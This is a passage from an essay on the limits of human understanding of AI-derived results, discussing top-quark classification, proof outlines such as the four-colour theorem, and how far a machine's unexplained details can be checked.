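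Schwartz's example from particle physics is more persuasive. Top quarks are unstable particles, and neural networks are better than traditional methods at recognising them from the spray of particles they decay into. Physicists can extract a few simple quantities that account for part of the network's success, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. He thinks the machine's power lies in the part they don't explain, and that this part will grow.

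That remainder could contain a concept that people lack. It could also consist of thousands of tiny correlations that have nothing in common and each improve the answer slightly, like the 633 configurations. Physicists would then have a machine that outperforms them, but they wouldn't be missing a concept. A real concept should carry over to other problems, so it would help to check whether the same remainder does before treating it as evidence of superhuman understanding.

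### Whether an outline is enough

If some results are too large to learn in full, people might settle for an outline and leave the details to a program, as mathematicians already do with the four-colour theorem. The outline of that proof starts from the fact that regions on a flat map have fewer than six neighbours on average, which is why some small configuration is unavoidable. On a map drawn on a doughnut, every region can have exactly six. Someone who knows only the outline can therefore explain why the argument doesn't carry over to the doughnut, which is part of the third degree of understanding.

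An outline is less useful to someone who wants to build on the method, because new work often depends on a detail. It can also be wrong. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) notes that formal proofs already sometimes differ from the English text they are supposed to match, so a reader may trust the statement of a theorem but not the ideas offered to support it. For most of history, trust in the two went together. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* observes that people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so convincing others meant explaining the proof to them.

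In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede propose a stricter standard. They define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from, so code that nobody understands isn't a proof. This definition captures what mathematicians want from each other's work. But it can't settle whether some results are beyond human understanding, because whether the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't depend on what we call the code.

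An outline's usefulness under a legibility cap depends on how reliably the details can be checked. A proof checker verifies every step of a theorem's proof that people skip, so they risk little by learning only the plan. No comparable check exists for the details of a machine's rule for running an electricity grid, so engineers who know only its outline could still be surprised by how it behaves in a rare storm.
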